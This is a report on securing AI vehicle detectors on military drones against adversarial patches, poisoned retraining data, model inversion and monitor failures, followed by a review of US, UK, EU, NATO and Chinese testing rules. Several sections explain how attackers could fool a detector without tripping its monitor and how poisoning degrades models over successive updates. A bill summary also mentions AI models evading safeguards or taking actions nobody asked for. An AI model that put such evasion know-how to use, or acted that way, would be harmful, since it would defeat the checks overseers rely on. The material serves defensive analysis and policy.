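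A common solution is to raise an alarm only if the problem persists over several frames. *A Multi-Task Deep Learning Framework for Real-Time Intelligent Video Surveillance* (2026) attributes most of its drop in false fire alarms, from 52% to 4%, to this rule. If errors in different frames were independent, requiring three flagged frames in a row would reduce the drone's false alarms to about one every nine million hours.

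But consecutive frames are nearly identical, so whatever confused the monitor in one frame will probably confuse it in the next. Suppose that after one false flag, the next frame has a 90% chance of another. False flags then come in runs that last ten frames on average, since $1/(1-0.9)=10$. The monitor still flags 10.8 frames an hour, but they form only 1.08 runs, and $0.9^2=81\%$ of the runs last at least three frames. The drone therefore raises

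$$1.08\times0.81\approx0.87\ \text{false alarms an hour}.$$

Most of the reduction from 10.8 comes from counting each run as one alarm. The three-frame rule removes only 19% of the runs. Requiring 30 frames would reduce false alarms to about one every 20 hours, but the warning would come a second later, and a patch that works only from a narrow angle may be in view for less than a second.

Weather and light often cause such runs of errors. *Towards Causal Physical Error Discovery in Video Analytics Systems* (2024) shows software undercounting a group of people as they walk into a dark part of the scene. *The missing link* (2021) describes how rain or snow could make a car misjudge an oncoming vehicle's position in frame after frame, then misjudge its speed and turn in front of it. Snow also affects every drone in the area, so a second drone's alarm may add little evidence.

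### Telling an attack from ordinary change

An alarm shows that something is unusual, but seldom who caused it.

| What operators notice | Ordinary cause | Hostile cause | Evidence that could help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grey, low-contrast video | Fog, a burning building | Smoke screen | Weather reports, thermal camera |
| Fewer vehicles detected | Snow, vehicles moved away | New camouflage or patches | People checking frames with no detections |
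| Noisy or frozen video | Loose cable, damaged camera | Jamming | Other drones nearby, radio measurements |
| Position that doesn't match the map | Faulty receiver | False satellite signals | Landmarks in the video |
| Vehicle of an unfamiliar type | New equipment | Decoy | Heat, tracks, movement over several days |

Drift is harder to measure in a war because nobody can supply the correct labels for footage of enemy territory. Suppose that detectors on one part of the front usually report 400 trucks a week and now report 300. Chance typically changes the total by about 20, so something else caused the drop. The trucks may have left or may be hidden under new nets. People could examine 200 random frames in which the detector found nothing. If they usually find one missed truck and now find eight, the detector has become worse, but they still won't know whether the enemy designed the nets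 to fool it.

The same attribution problem arises in Ukraine, where jamming is routine. *Without GPS and constant communication*, by the Ukrainian news agency UNN, describes attacks on satellite navigation, control channels and data links, after which onboard software takes over some of the operator's work. Although these attacks are confirmed, if a drone then hits the wrong target, the cause could be a false position or an ordinary detection error, and the wreckage may not show which.

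The US think tank ISW reports in *Russia is integrating AI models into its cognitive warfare campaign against Ukraine* that Russian soldiers have also been infiltrating areas and raising flags since at least September 2025 to mislead people who map the front from online videos. Russian sources later began using AI to insert soldiers with flags into footage of places Russian troops hadn't reached. ISW counted at least 35 suspected videos between June and August 2026, and detection software flagged at least ten of them as AI-altered with high confidence. The campaign targeted human analysts. A decision-support system that processes online videos could pick up the same false claims, but the campaign doesn't prove this.

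Ukraine's own detection figures don't show whether an attack on a model has succeeded in combat. If its system finds 70% of enemy targets, as the defence ministry claims, the 30% it misses could include trucks under trees, targets in blurred video and targets protected by evasion attacks. The false report about the Chinese ship was apparently an ordinary error. None of these cases confirms that a patch or poisoned dataset has defeated a model in combat. The lack of confirmed cases is only weak evidence that it hasn't happened, because the victim would not want to reveal the weakness and the attacker would want to keep using it.

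### When the checks disagree

Comparing sensors can expose errors that are not apparent from any one sensor's data. *Fault-Tolerant Perception for Automated Driving A Lightweight Monitoring Approach* (2021) tested two kinds of check on objects whose reported positions were all wrong by the same distance. A check against a grid of sensor data with 20-centimetre cells caught more than 90% of 40-centimetre errors. A check on whether each object had moved plausibly over time missed them, because a constant error leaves the movement consistent. The same problem would arise if false satellite signals shifted a drone's reported position by 300 metres. Its track would look smooth, and only a comparison with an independent reference, such as the landscape below, would reveal the shift.

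The army also has to decide what the drone may do after a check fails. For example, if the camera detects a launcher but the thermal image shows a cold object, the drone could mark the launcher as unconfirmed and send both images to the operator. If its position were also uncertain, it could stop proposing targets and fly home.

These limits matter more when there is no operator to ask. In UNITED24 Media's *How Ukraine’s Exclusive War Data Trains AI*, Yurii Myronenko, inspector general at the Ukrainian defence ministry, says that AI recommends a target and the operator decides. But Ukraine's Ministry of Defence describes systems that enter a designated area, detect a target autonomously and act "in accordance with the mission logic". An expert told UNN that an error during a 200-kilometre autonomous flight could endanger friendly forces or civilians. Commanders have to set the limits for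 such a flight before take-off.

As with the Plymouth boat, an enemy could exploit strict limits by making the sensors disagree, perhaps with just a smoke pot. A commander might accept this risk for a drone that could otherwise strike a civilian lorry, but not for one defending a city against missiles. The limits should therefore depend on the mission, and a red team should measure how often it can trigger them.

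### Retraining on footage the enemy helped to stage

Armies retrain their detectors because the war changes. Myronenko says in *Inside Ukraine's plans to become a global military data hub* (Macaulay, 2026) that the cameras, distances and angles keep changing, so Ukraine constantly updates its dataset. The Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *Over 50,000 video streams monthly* describes these updates as daily. UNITED24 Media's *What Can Ukraine's Battlefield AI Do?* reports that a technology can go from idea to real-world testing within weeks, and that the ministry's testing ground ran more than 550 tests in its first year.

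People can check only part of the new footage. Ritters (2026) reports in *Ukraine is now the world's AI war lab* that Ukraine's archive holds more than two million hours of drone footage and grows by over five terabytes a day. If an hour of video takes up two gigabytes, that is more than 2,500 hours a day, and watching it all at normal speed would take more than 300 people working eight-hour shifts. Myronenko says that the ministry picks the best samples by hand. This keeps out blurred or useless footage, but clear footage of a well-made decoy could still be selected.

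Small datasets make planted scenes more dangerous. According to *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, by the US think tank CSIS, Ukrainian companies train small models on small datasets so that they can quickly retrain them to run on cheap chips. The data may come from a company's own operations or from social media. If a company has 200 images of a rocket launcher and its drones then collect 100 images of plywood copies, a third of the examples in that class will be fake. The next detector may learn features of the plywood and send more drones after decoys.

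The enemy can also teach a detector to ignore real vehicles without breaking into a computer. Suppose a patch on truck roofs makes the current detector miss the trucks in 80% of frames, and the army uses this detector to propose boxes for its annotators. Out of 1,000 new frames of patched trucks, 800 will reach the annotators without a box. If busy annotators add half of the missing boxes, the other 400 frames will train the next detector to treat patched trucks as background. That detector will then propose even fewer boxes, so the attack gets stronger with each update.

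An enemy can mislead models that learn from its behaviour. Antena 3's *Ce este „Modelul 13”, sistemul AI dezvoltat de NATO* describes a NATO-built model that forecasts the next day's Russian drone attacks from earlier attacks, weather and terrain. If Russia learned how the forecasts worked, it could attack in a regular pattern for some weeks, then change the pattern for an important attack.

### Quarantine, reference tests, slower updates and rollback

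An army can respond in several ways, but most of them cost it time.

| Response | How it works | What it can miss | Cost in speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quarantine | Hold new footage until other evidence confirms what it shows | Decoys that nobody inspects | The waiting period |
| Trusted reference test | Test each version on vehicles whose identity is certain | Failures on equipment not in the test | Hours to run, perhaps weeks to extend |
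| Slower updates | Try each version on a few drones first | Triggers that don't appear during the trial | Most drones keep the old model |
| Rollback | Return to an earlier version after a failure | Harm done before anyone notices | Quick where links work, but later improvements are lost |

Quarantine can expose a decoy because a launcher that hasn't moved for two weeks, or that splinters when a shell hits it, probably isn't real. But suppose the enemy changes its camouflage every 21 days. If collecting footage takes a week and training and testing take three days, a new detector reaches the drones on day 10 and is useful for 11 days. A two-week quarantine delays it until day 24, three days after the enemy has switched to the next pattern.

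One compromise is to train two detectors. The fast one would use all new footage but could only suggest possible vehicles to an operator. The slow one would use only confirmed footage and would control anything the drone does by itself. Analysts could start by investigating footage where the two disagreed about a vehicle. A cheap drone may not have room for both, so the fast detector might have to run at the ground station, where it couldn't help once the link failed.

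Trusted reference images should come from scenes that the enemy couldn't arrange, such as captured trucks that the army films under different camouflage nets. Engineers should compare each new version with a fixed standard as well as with the previous version. If they compare it only with the previous version and allow a loss of up to one percentage point per weekly update, a detector could fall from finding 90% of launchers to 70% in 20 weeks without failing a test. The enemy could cause this decline by adding a small amount of poisoned data to each update.

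The monitor also needs a reference test. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) points out that developers may retrain the monitor along with the model in response to unfamiliar data. Once both have been trained on footage of a decoy, the monitor will no longer flag the decoy as unfamiliar.

Rollback helps most if engineers know when the poisoned data entered the training set. If the first staged footage arrived in March and the army notices in June, it has to go back to a February detector that was not trained on the enemy's spring camouflage. With good provenance records, engineers could instead remove the staged footage and retrain, which takes longer but keeps the rest of the training data.

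### Operating without a link

Myronenko says that battlefield conditions always cause communication problems. A drone without a link has to record its own evidence, and its storage is limited. An hour of video might take two gigabytes, while a list of that hour's detections, with ten boxes per frame, would need about 20 megabytes. The drone could therefore keep the full list, the model's version number and every alarm, but save video only from the seconds around each alarm. This saves space but loses video of attacks that no monitor noticed, so the drone should also save some random clips.

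The logs that reach headquarters can also be misleading, because they come only from drones that survive. Suppose an army flies 100 missions and loses 20 drones. An evasion attack fools the detector on 12 missions, and ten of those drones are lost. The returning logs show an attack on two of 80 missions, or 2.5%, when the true rate is 12%. Analysts should treat missing logs as missing data and look for places where drones disappear unusually often.

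A disconnected drone can still check a model's signature, but it can't tell whether headquarters has withdrawn the signing key. One solution is to give each model a permit that expires after, say, seven days, and to sign the permit with a separate key. A unit can renew the permit by radio or from a memory card. If the permit expires, the drone can still fly and send video but turns off automatic targeting. This limits how long a withdrawn model stays in use, but a unit that is surrounded and can't renew its permit for ten days loses automatic targeting for the last three.

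Expiry dates need a reliable clock, and drones often take the time from satellite signals. An enemy who can fake those signals might set the clock forward to make every permit expire, or back to keep an old one valid. The drone should have its own clock and reject sudden jumps in satellite time.

### What a captured model reveals

An enemy who extracts the detector from a captured drone may get the monitor too, if both are on the same chip. The enemy can then look for an adversarial patch that fools the detector without setting off an alarm.

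Capturing a detector helps the enemy more if the detector has been hardened. In the tests by Wang and colleagues, an attacker could defeat the ordinary fine-tuned detector without the finished model, but needed the finished model to defeat ARMOR, the hardened detector.

The enemy may also try to learn about the training data through model inversion. *Model Inversion Attacks* (Zhou, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) defines this as using access to a trained model to reconstruct training examples or infer private characteristics. For example, the attacker might start with a generated image and keep changing it until the model classifies it as a tank with high confidence.

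*An Automated, Scalable Machine Learning Model Inversion Assessment Pipeline* describes a way to measure this risk before deployment. Nathaniel Bastian, who manages SABER, wrote the paper with three other researchers. Their software reconstructs many images for each class, has another model caption them, and calculates four scores. It then averages the scores and rates the risk as low below 55%, medium from 55% to 65%, and high above 65%.

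The researchers first tested models that sort pictures into ten everyday classes. With one captioning model, a VGG16 model scored 69%, MobileNetV2 64% and ResNet50 56%, so the model's design affected how much leaked. Making 100 reconstructions per class instead of ten did not significantly increase the scores. The researchers then trained a VGG16 model on five classes of military vehicle. In a second run, they tuned the attacker's image generator and captioning tools on the training data itself to simulate a worst case.

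| Score | What it measures | First run | Tuned tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quality loss | How often a separate model puts the reconstructions in the right class | 100% | 97% |
| Feature loss | How often the captions point to the right class | 14.6% | 27.7% |
| Label loss | How often a model that links images and text picks the right class name | 25.8% | 33.2% |
| Model stealing loss | How well a copy tuned on the reconstructions classifies the original training images | 23.3% | 26.3% |
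| Average | | 40.9% | 46.0% |

Both averages are in the low-risk band, and the first may overstate the leak. Three of its four scores are close to the roughly 20% that guessing among five classes would give. The fourth, for quality, is perfect, but the researchers say it doesn't capture what the images really show, because their software keeps only reconstructions that the target model already classifies correctly. With that perfect score included, the average would be 40% even if the other three scores were 20% each.

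The reconstructions were also poor training material. The separate model classified about 70% of test images correctly before the researchers fine-tuned it on the reconstructions, and only 25% afterward. An enemy trying to copy the detector this way would have made its own model less accurate.

Captured detectors may leak more than these low scores suggest. The military model was right on only about 70% of test images, and the researchers think its low accuracy partly explains the scores. The VGG16 model they tested on everyday pictures was much more accurate and leaked more. They also tested models that label whole images, not object detectors. Tuning the tools on real pictures of the vehicles may be more realistic than it seems, because the enemy can photograph its own tanks.

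The scores measure how much the reconstructions reveal about each class, not whether they match particular training images. *Deep Models Under the GAN* (2017) warned that inversion may recover only typical examples with little resemblance to the real data. An enemy would learn nothing new from a blurred, typical image of one of its own tanks, but a recognisable treeline behind the tank could reveal where a drone had been filming. An army worried about this would need a test that compares reconstructions with individual training frames.

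The enemy may be able to get some of the most useful information without inverting the model. A detector's settings often include the names of its classes. If the list has three types of air-defence launcher but not the newest one, the enemy knows which launcher the drones are least likely to identify. The army can avoid this by storing only class numbers on the drone and keeping the names at the ground station, provided the drone doesn't have to choose targets by itself.

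## Defence rules and the capacity to test

Most of the safeguards that could protect the drone's vehicle detector are optional. The cyber agencies only encourage defence companies to sign and log their training data, and each organisation in the US Department of Defense chooses which parts of the department's July 2025 security guide to follow. In December 2025, Congress ordered the department to make some protections compulsory. A month later, the department adopted a strategy to deploy new commercial models within 30 days of their release. To do both, it needs enough testers to examine each model quickly.

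### What Sections 1512 and 1513 require

Congress sets US defence policy each year in the National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA). *The NDAA* (Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold, 2026) reports nearly two dozen AI provisions in the act for fiscal year 2026. Many speed up adoption, while others require the defence department to write standards.

In *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1512* (2025), the U.S. Congress gave the Department of Defense 180 days to write and implement a policy for securing all its AI systems. The policy must cover model files that run malicious code, tampering, data leaks, prompt injection, model theft, jailbreaks and attacks through suppliers. It must also include standards for testing, auditing and monitoring.

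Data poisoning is not on this list. The Congressional Research Service's *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act* (2026) places it in Section 1512, but the law mentions it in Section 1513, which sets no deadline for the rules it requires. The department could still treat poisoned data as an attack through suppliers and cover it in the first policy.

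Neither section names evasion attacks, such as putting an adversarial patch on a vehicle's roof to fool a detector. A crew can do this without altering or stealing the detector or breaking into a supplier's network. The list in Section 1512 isn't exhaustive, so the department can add such attacks. But officials who followed the list literally could write a thorough policy for chatbots and model files that leaves out one of the attacks a drone is most likely to face.

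In *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1513* (2025), the U.S. Congress required the Department of Defense to develop a security framework and then change its purchasing rules so that contractors that develop, deploy, store or host AI for the department have to follow it. The framework must address insider threats, poisoned data, counterfeit parts, tampering and theft, and include continuous monitoring and incident reporting.

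For the company that builds the drone's detector, the rules would cover the training images, the code, the weights and the software that tests the model. They would not directly cover a labelling firm the company hires or whoever published the base model, because neither has a contract with the department. The department could require the company to pass the rules on to the labelling firm, but that would not bind a stranger who uploaded the base model to a public repository.

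The law also requires the department to match security to risk and to concentrate on the most capable AI systems. A large language model will therefore probably get stricter protection than a small detector on a cheap drone, although the enemy is much more likely to capture the drone. The department must also weigh the benefits of each requirement against how much it would slow development. A contractor who dislikes a requirement can therefore object that it slows development too much, a type of argument Congress has already endorsed.

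Section 1533 of the National Defense Authorization Act creates a team to write department-wide standards and test procedures for AI models. Apollo Research's *Seven Provisions in the National Defense Authorization Act* (2025) welcomes this and recommends that testers decide on acceptable failure rates before they start. Apollo's business is evaluating AI models, so it has an interest in more testing, but the advice is sound, because officials who see the results first may be tempted to choose a threshold that the model passes.

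Section 1532 bans AI from DeepSeek and from companies in China, Russia, Iran and North Korea, with waivers for purposes such as research and evaluation. To enforce the ban fully, the department would need to know which public model a supplier started from, but many suppliers don't provide an AI bill of materials.

### The pause in contractor certification

Congress wanted the department to build the new framework on existing ones as far as possible, including the Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC), which checks whether contractors protect certain kinds of sensitive data. Crowell & Moring's *CMMC for AI* (January 2026), written for contractors, points out that CMMC began with a provision in the fiscal year 2020 act and took years to finalise. Many companies still weren't ready when it came into effect.

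In July 2026, the department suspended the second phase of CMMC, which would have required outside assessors to confirm that contractors complied. The phase was due to start that autumn, according to *Pentagon pores over heaps of industry feedback on CMMC reform* (Harper, 2026). A task force is now reviewing the whole programme. In the meantime, contractors mostly assess themselves against an existing NIST standard, and the government checks some of them.

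The department's chief information officer, Kirsten Davies, argued that CMMC was too hard on small businesses and that a certificate shows a company's security only on the day of the check. More than half of some 1,100 responses to the department's questions supported the pause, which is unsurprising because the department had asked the contractors who bear the costs. The assessors who would have done the checks also have a financial interest, but they reasonably asked how anyone would now prove that companies follow the rules.

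The suspension doesn't cancel Section 1513, and the department could base the AI framework on NIST's standards alone. But for now the department has lost the outside assessors who might have checked whether contractors followed that framework. Restoring CMMC unchanged wouldn't be enough, because CMMC mainly protects information from theft. A contractor could guard its files perfectly and still train a detector on poisoned images. An assessor would have to check hashes, labelling records and build attestations to detect the poisoning, and few cybersecurity assessors are likely to have done this.

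### The 2026 push for speed

The department published its AI Acceleration Strategy in January 2026. *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System* (Kane and Chaudhry, 2026) explains that the strategy requires the department to adopt the most advanced models within 30 days of release but leaves the method to later guidance. The strategy also created a Barrier Removal Board, which can waive non-statutory requirements on testing, contracting and hiring.

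The board can't waive Section 1512, because it is a statute. But the policy that the department writes under it will contain many details that Congress never specified, such as how many attacks a red team must try or how long a test must last, and the board may be able to waive those. Congress has therefore guaranteed a policy without guaranteeing that each system will go through every test in it.

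In June, President Trump signed *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which covers AI for the armed forces and intelligence agencies. Its four themes are adoption, adaptation, assurance and accountability. Small Wars Journal's *Speed Over Caution* (2026) describes the memorandum as a decisive shift in priority from cautious governance to speed.

The memorandum requires agencies to produce standard testing methods and baseline security practices. They must also ensure that no company can disable a model that soldiers depend on, or materially change it without the government's knowledge and approval. This rule would help with hosted models, which a supplier might otherwise update after the red team has finished. Crowell & Moring's *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI and Streamline Procurement* (2026) predicts that the four themes will become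 contract requirements.

The memorandum also directs agencies to set up shared exchanges for AI data and models, accessible from several secure networks. Sharing saves money, and a central store is easier to protect than dozens of small ones. But a poisoned dataset in an exchange could reach many agencies at once, and Ukraine's shared archive carries a similar risk. The exchanges would therefore need signatures and provenance records from the start.

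The law and the memorandum together produce a crowded timetable.

| Task | Required by | Due |
|---|---|---|
| Policy for securing all AI systems | Section 1512 | 16 June 2026 |
| Progress report on the contractor framework | Section 1513 | 16 June 2026 |
| Report to Congress on current AI security and its gaps | Section 1512 | 31 August 2026 |
| Updated directive on autonomous weapons | NSPM-11 | 3 September 2026 |
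| Standard testing methods | NSPM-11 | 3 October 2026 |
| Baseline security practices | NSPM-11 | 3 October 2026 |
| The contractor framework itself | Section 1513 | No date |

It is unclear whether the department met the June deadlines for the policy and the progress report. Several of these documents may never become public. The reports go to congressional committees, and officials must first submit the testing methods for review, at whatever classification level they consider appropriate. A company that wants to prepare for the new tests may therefore have to wait until they appear in its contract.

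### The case for speed

The White House argues that earlier administrations slowed adoption with "undue bureaucracy" and left forces dependent on single suppliers while rivals kept deploying their own AI. It wants to close the gap between the models available to the public and those available to national security staff. Vincent (2026) reports in *Bipartisan Senate bill would push DOD to expand its oversight* that defence officials also say they need AI to make decisions faster than opposing militaries.

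Delay can also make a system less safe. If a supplier fixes a weakness to prompt injection in its latest model, a department that takes a year to approve the update will keep using the vulnerable version until then. An old version of the drone's detector may likewise miss vehicles under new camouflage. Having several suppliers also helps, because an army can switch to another model if it finds a backdoor in the first.

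Even Kane and Chaudhry, who criticise the strategy, think the department was right to remove many of its old barriers. They also report that the department missed its own July deadline for the first demonstrations of its priority AI projects and had said nothing about their status. Waiving rules was evidently not enough to get the projects working on time.

### The case that testing can't keep up

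Kane and Chaudhry argue that the department's habit of testing a system once and then using it for years suited software that did one task and stayed the same. Language models do many tasks and change constantly. In May 2026, the department increased the number of advanced AI suppliers cleared for its most secret networks from one to eight, but it didn't add testers, test facilities or lawyers to match.

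They support this with results from the HalluLens benchmark, on which leading models gave false answers to between 27% and 85% of short factual questions. When asked about things that don't exist, models invented an answer up to 94% of the time. The study was published in April 2025, and suppliers have since replaced most of the models. The wide range is still a good reason to test each model on the task it will do, because a model that summarises well may be unreliable on names and dates.

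Kane and Chaudhry also think that rushed testing could eventually slow adoption, because soldiers who discover a model's failures for themselves will stop trusting it and work around it. That may be true of a drafting tool whose mistakes are easy to see, but soldiers seem more likely to trust a convincing intelligence summary too much, which Kane and Chaudhry also warn about. They write that US forces used Claude through Maven to generate and rank roughly 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the war against Iran. At that rate, about one target every 86 seconds, an undiscovered flaw could have affected many targets before anybody noticed.

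Some of their criticism of the presidential memorandum goes too far. The 30-day rule for deploying new models, which they attribute to the memorandum, comes from the January strategy. The memorandum only calls for rapid adoption "without delay". They also say that it doesn't make any office responsible for assurance, but it assigns the testing methods to the defence secretary, acting through the director of the National Security Agency, and to the director of national intelligence. They are right that it doesn't direct money to the work. For instance, it calls for plans for an AI test range, but only if Congress provides the funds.

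A rough calculation shows what the 30-day rule would demand. Suppose that five suppliers each release a new model every two months, which makes 30 models a year. If a proper red-team exercise takes six weeks, testing them all takes

$$30\times6=180\ \text{team-weeks a year},\qquad \frac{180}{45}=4\ \text{teams},$$

assuming that each team works 45 weeks a year. The department could probably find four teams. But hiring more people doesn't by itself make a six-week exercise fit into 30 days. Testers would have to split the work between several teams or begin before the public release, which they can do only if suppliers give them early access.

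The department could also release a model in stages. It might allow a new model to draft unclassified letters after a short test, and require the full six weeks before anyone connects it to intelligence reports or target lists. But users may not keep to these limits, and a chatbot's answer can end up in an intelligence report, as happened with the Chinese ship.

### Fewer people in the test office

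The Director of Operational Test and Evaluation oversees tests of major US weapons in realistic conditions and reports on them to Congress. In May 2025, defence secretary Pete Hegseth cut the director's office from 94 people to 46 and ended its contractor support. He said a review had found redundant work that the law didn't require, and he expected the cuts to save more than $300 million a year.

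The cut left fewer people outside the Army, Navy and Air Force who can ask whether a test was hard enough. Those services still run operational tests through their own test organisations, but a service that is keen to deploy an AI detector may choose easy test images without meaning to. The department's testers also had little experience with AI before the cut, as CDAO acknowledged in 2024.

Congress has protected some of the remaining testing capacity. Section 1507 of the 2026 act bars the defence secretary from eliminating certain cyber red teams that support operational tests unless he first gives Congress a specified certification. A cyber red team can break into a data store but may not know how to design an adversarial patch or poison a dataset. Field (2026), in *Reading through the Lines of the FY2027 NDAA*, writes that the Senate's bill for the following year also includes provisions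 to improve testing. A provision in one chamber's bill would give small businesses grants to obtain CMMC certificates, which would address part of Davies's complaint about costs.

### Incident reports and the 30-day rule in Congress

The House Armed Services Committee's *H.R. 8800—National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027*, a subcommittee draft from May 2026, would create a central programme for reporting AI incidents and vulnerabilities. Incidents could include unintended harm, a serious loss of performance, or a system acting outside its approved limits. Near misses would count too, so the planned boarding of the Chinese ship would probably qualify. So would an exploitable weakness that a red team such as SABER's found during a test.

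Soldiers, civilian staff, contractors and subcontractors could report in good faith without fear of punishment for the report itself. This could encourage an analyst to admit trusting a chatbot too much. If a problem affected the whole department, officials would need a written plan and would have to confirm that any fixes were in place before the system went on operating. A commander might find that hard to accept during a war. The department would also have to send the congressional defence committees an unclassified count of the reports each year from 2027 to 2031, though the draft doesn't require anyone to publish the count.

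The same draft would write the 30-day goal into law. It would apply to central platforms that serve many parts of the department, such as GenAI.mil, and not to software for a single weapon, so the drone's detector would be exempt. The department would have to carry out adversarial testing and supply-chain checks, keep a registry of model versions, and follow existing testing law along with Sections 1512 and 1513 of the 2026 act. But the draft requires measurements only of how long it takes to evaluate, approve, deploy and update a model. Officials judged only on speed have a reason to choose shorter tests. Counting the serious flaws that testers find before release, and those that users find afterwards, would help to offset that incentive.

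A third provision would update the rules on autonomous weapons and extend them to decision-support systems that develop targets or recommend weapons. The updated rules would cover testing, training, records for audits, and the approval of systems after their models or data have changed. Maven would presumably fall under them.

MeriTalk reports that the full committee's bill kept the incident programme. The House passed its version in July by 216 votes to 212 (Williams, 2026, *House narrowly passes $1.15 trillion defense bill*). The Senate committee's bill also includes a central store of incident reports and would set validation and testing requirements for autonomous weapons and AI (Breaking Defense, 2026, *SASC's $1.14T defense policy bill creates combatant command for drones*).

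The Senate bill then stalled. LegiScan's *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026) records a 50–46 vote in July to begin debate, short of the 60 needed. Legal 500's *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook* (2026) reports that the disputes were over total spending and the war with Iran. By mid-November, negotiators were working on a compromise between the two versions, and no vote was expected before December. Both versions contain some form of incident reporting, so that requirement has a fair chance of surviving, though its details could change.

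Senators Jim Banks and Kirsten Gillibrand proposed a separate bill in October 2026 on companies that sell advanced AI to the department. Vincent reports that it would apply to companies with AI deals worth $100 million or more. They would have to tell the department who can access their model weights, how the weights are protected, and whether a model has evaded safeguards or taken actions that nobody asked for. They would have to report thefts of weights and similar incidents within 72 hours of discovering them, and serious vulnerabilities or worrying behaviour within seven days of determining that the problem is material. They would also have to certify every 90 days that their information was still accurate.

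The bill would give the department facts that it can't get by testing a finished model, such as whether an intruder had reached the training data. But it partly relies on companies to judge what is material, and a company can't report poisoned web pages it never noticed. The $100 million threshold would also leave out most small firms that build detectors for drones. If the bill passed, the department would have 180 days to write the regulations.

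### Britain, the European Union and NATO

The British defence ministry's main rules are in JSP 936, a directive on dependable AI published in November 2024. The directive puts into practice five ethical principles from 2022, one of which requires AI systems to be demonstrably reliable, robust and secure. It covers a system's whole life, from planning to use, and makes a named senior officer in each major defence organisation responsible for how that organisation applies it. This assigns responsibility more clearly than the American arrangement, in which the authorising official accepts the security risk but isn't responsible for the model's performance. However, the British arrangement depends heavily on the officer, who will need skilled testers to judge whether a supplier's evidence is sound. For protecting data and pipelines, British teams can use the NCSC's principles, which are more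 technical but are only guidance.

The European Union has no equivalent directive for its members' armed forces. The EU's AI Act, which imposes testing, record-keeping and cybersecurity duties on high-risk civilian systems, doesn't apply to systems exclusively for military use. The European Defence Agency's 2025 work on trustworthiness covers labelling, test data and testing tools in useful detail, but the agency can't make a national army follow it. A company that sells a detector to both a police force and an army might therefore have to keep detailed records for the police but none for the army, unless the army's contract requires them.

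NATO adopted six principles for the responsible use of AI in 2021. Under the reliability principle, members should test the safety, security and robustness of a system throughout its life. Under another principle, systems should be traceable, which can include reviewing their sources and methods, but the principle doesn't specify any form of data record, such as hashes or signatures. In its revised strategy of July 2024, NATO planned an alliance-wide network for testing AI, drawing on test centres linked to its innovation accelerator, DIANA. A shared network could help smaller members that can't afford their own red teams. It would also need rules on secrecy, because an adversarial patch that defeats one ally's detector may also work on several others.

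NATO leaves most enforcement of its principles to its members. A British company that wants to sell the same detector in Britain and the United States may therefore have to satisfy JSP 936 and the American framework separately, and repeat much of the testing, unless the two governments agree to accept each other's results.

### What China has published

China has published much less about how its armed forces test AI. Its December 2021 position paper on the military use of AI calls on countries to keep such systems safe, reliable and under human control, but doesn't set out test procedures or rules for training data.

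China's armed forces have general rules for testing equipment, which took effect in February 2022. An official summary describes performance tests, then operational tests before equipment enters full service, and further checks during use. The summary mentions the trend towards more intelligent equipment but gives no criteria for judging a model, recording where its data came from or protecting the computers that train it. More detailed rules may exist in secret. Other countries therefore can't tell from public documents how well a Chinese detector would resist an adversarial patch, and would have to find out by studying captured equipment or using a patch in battle.
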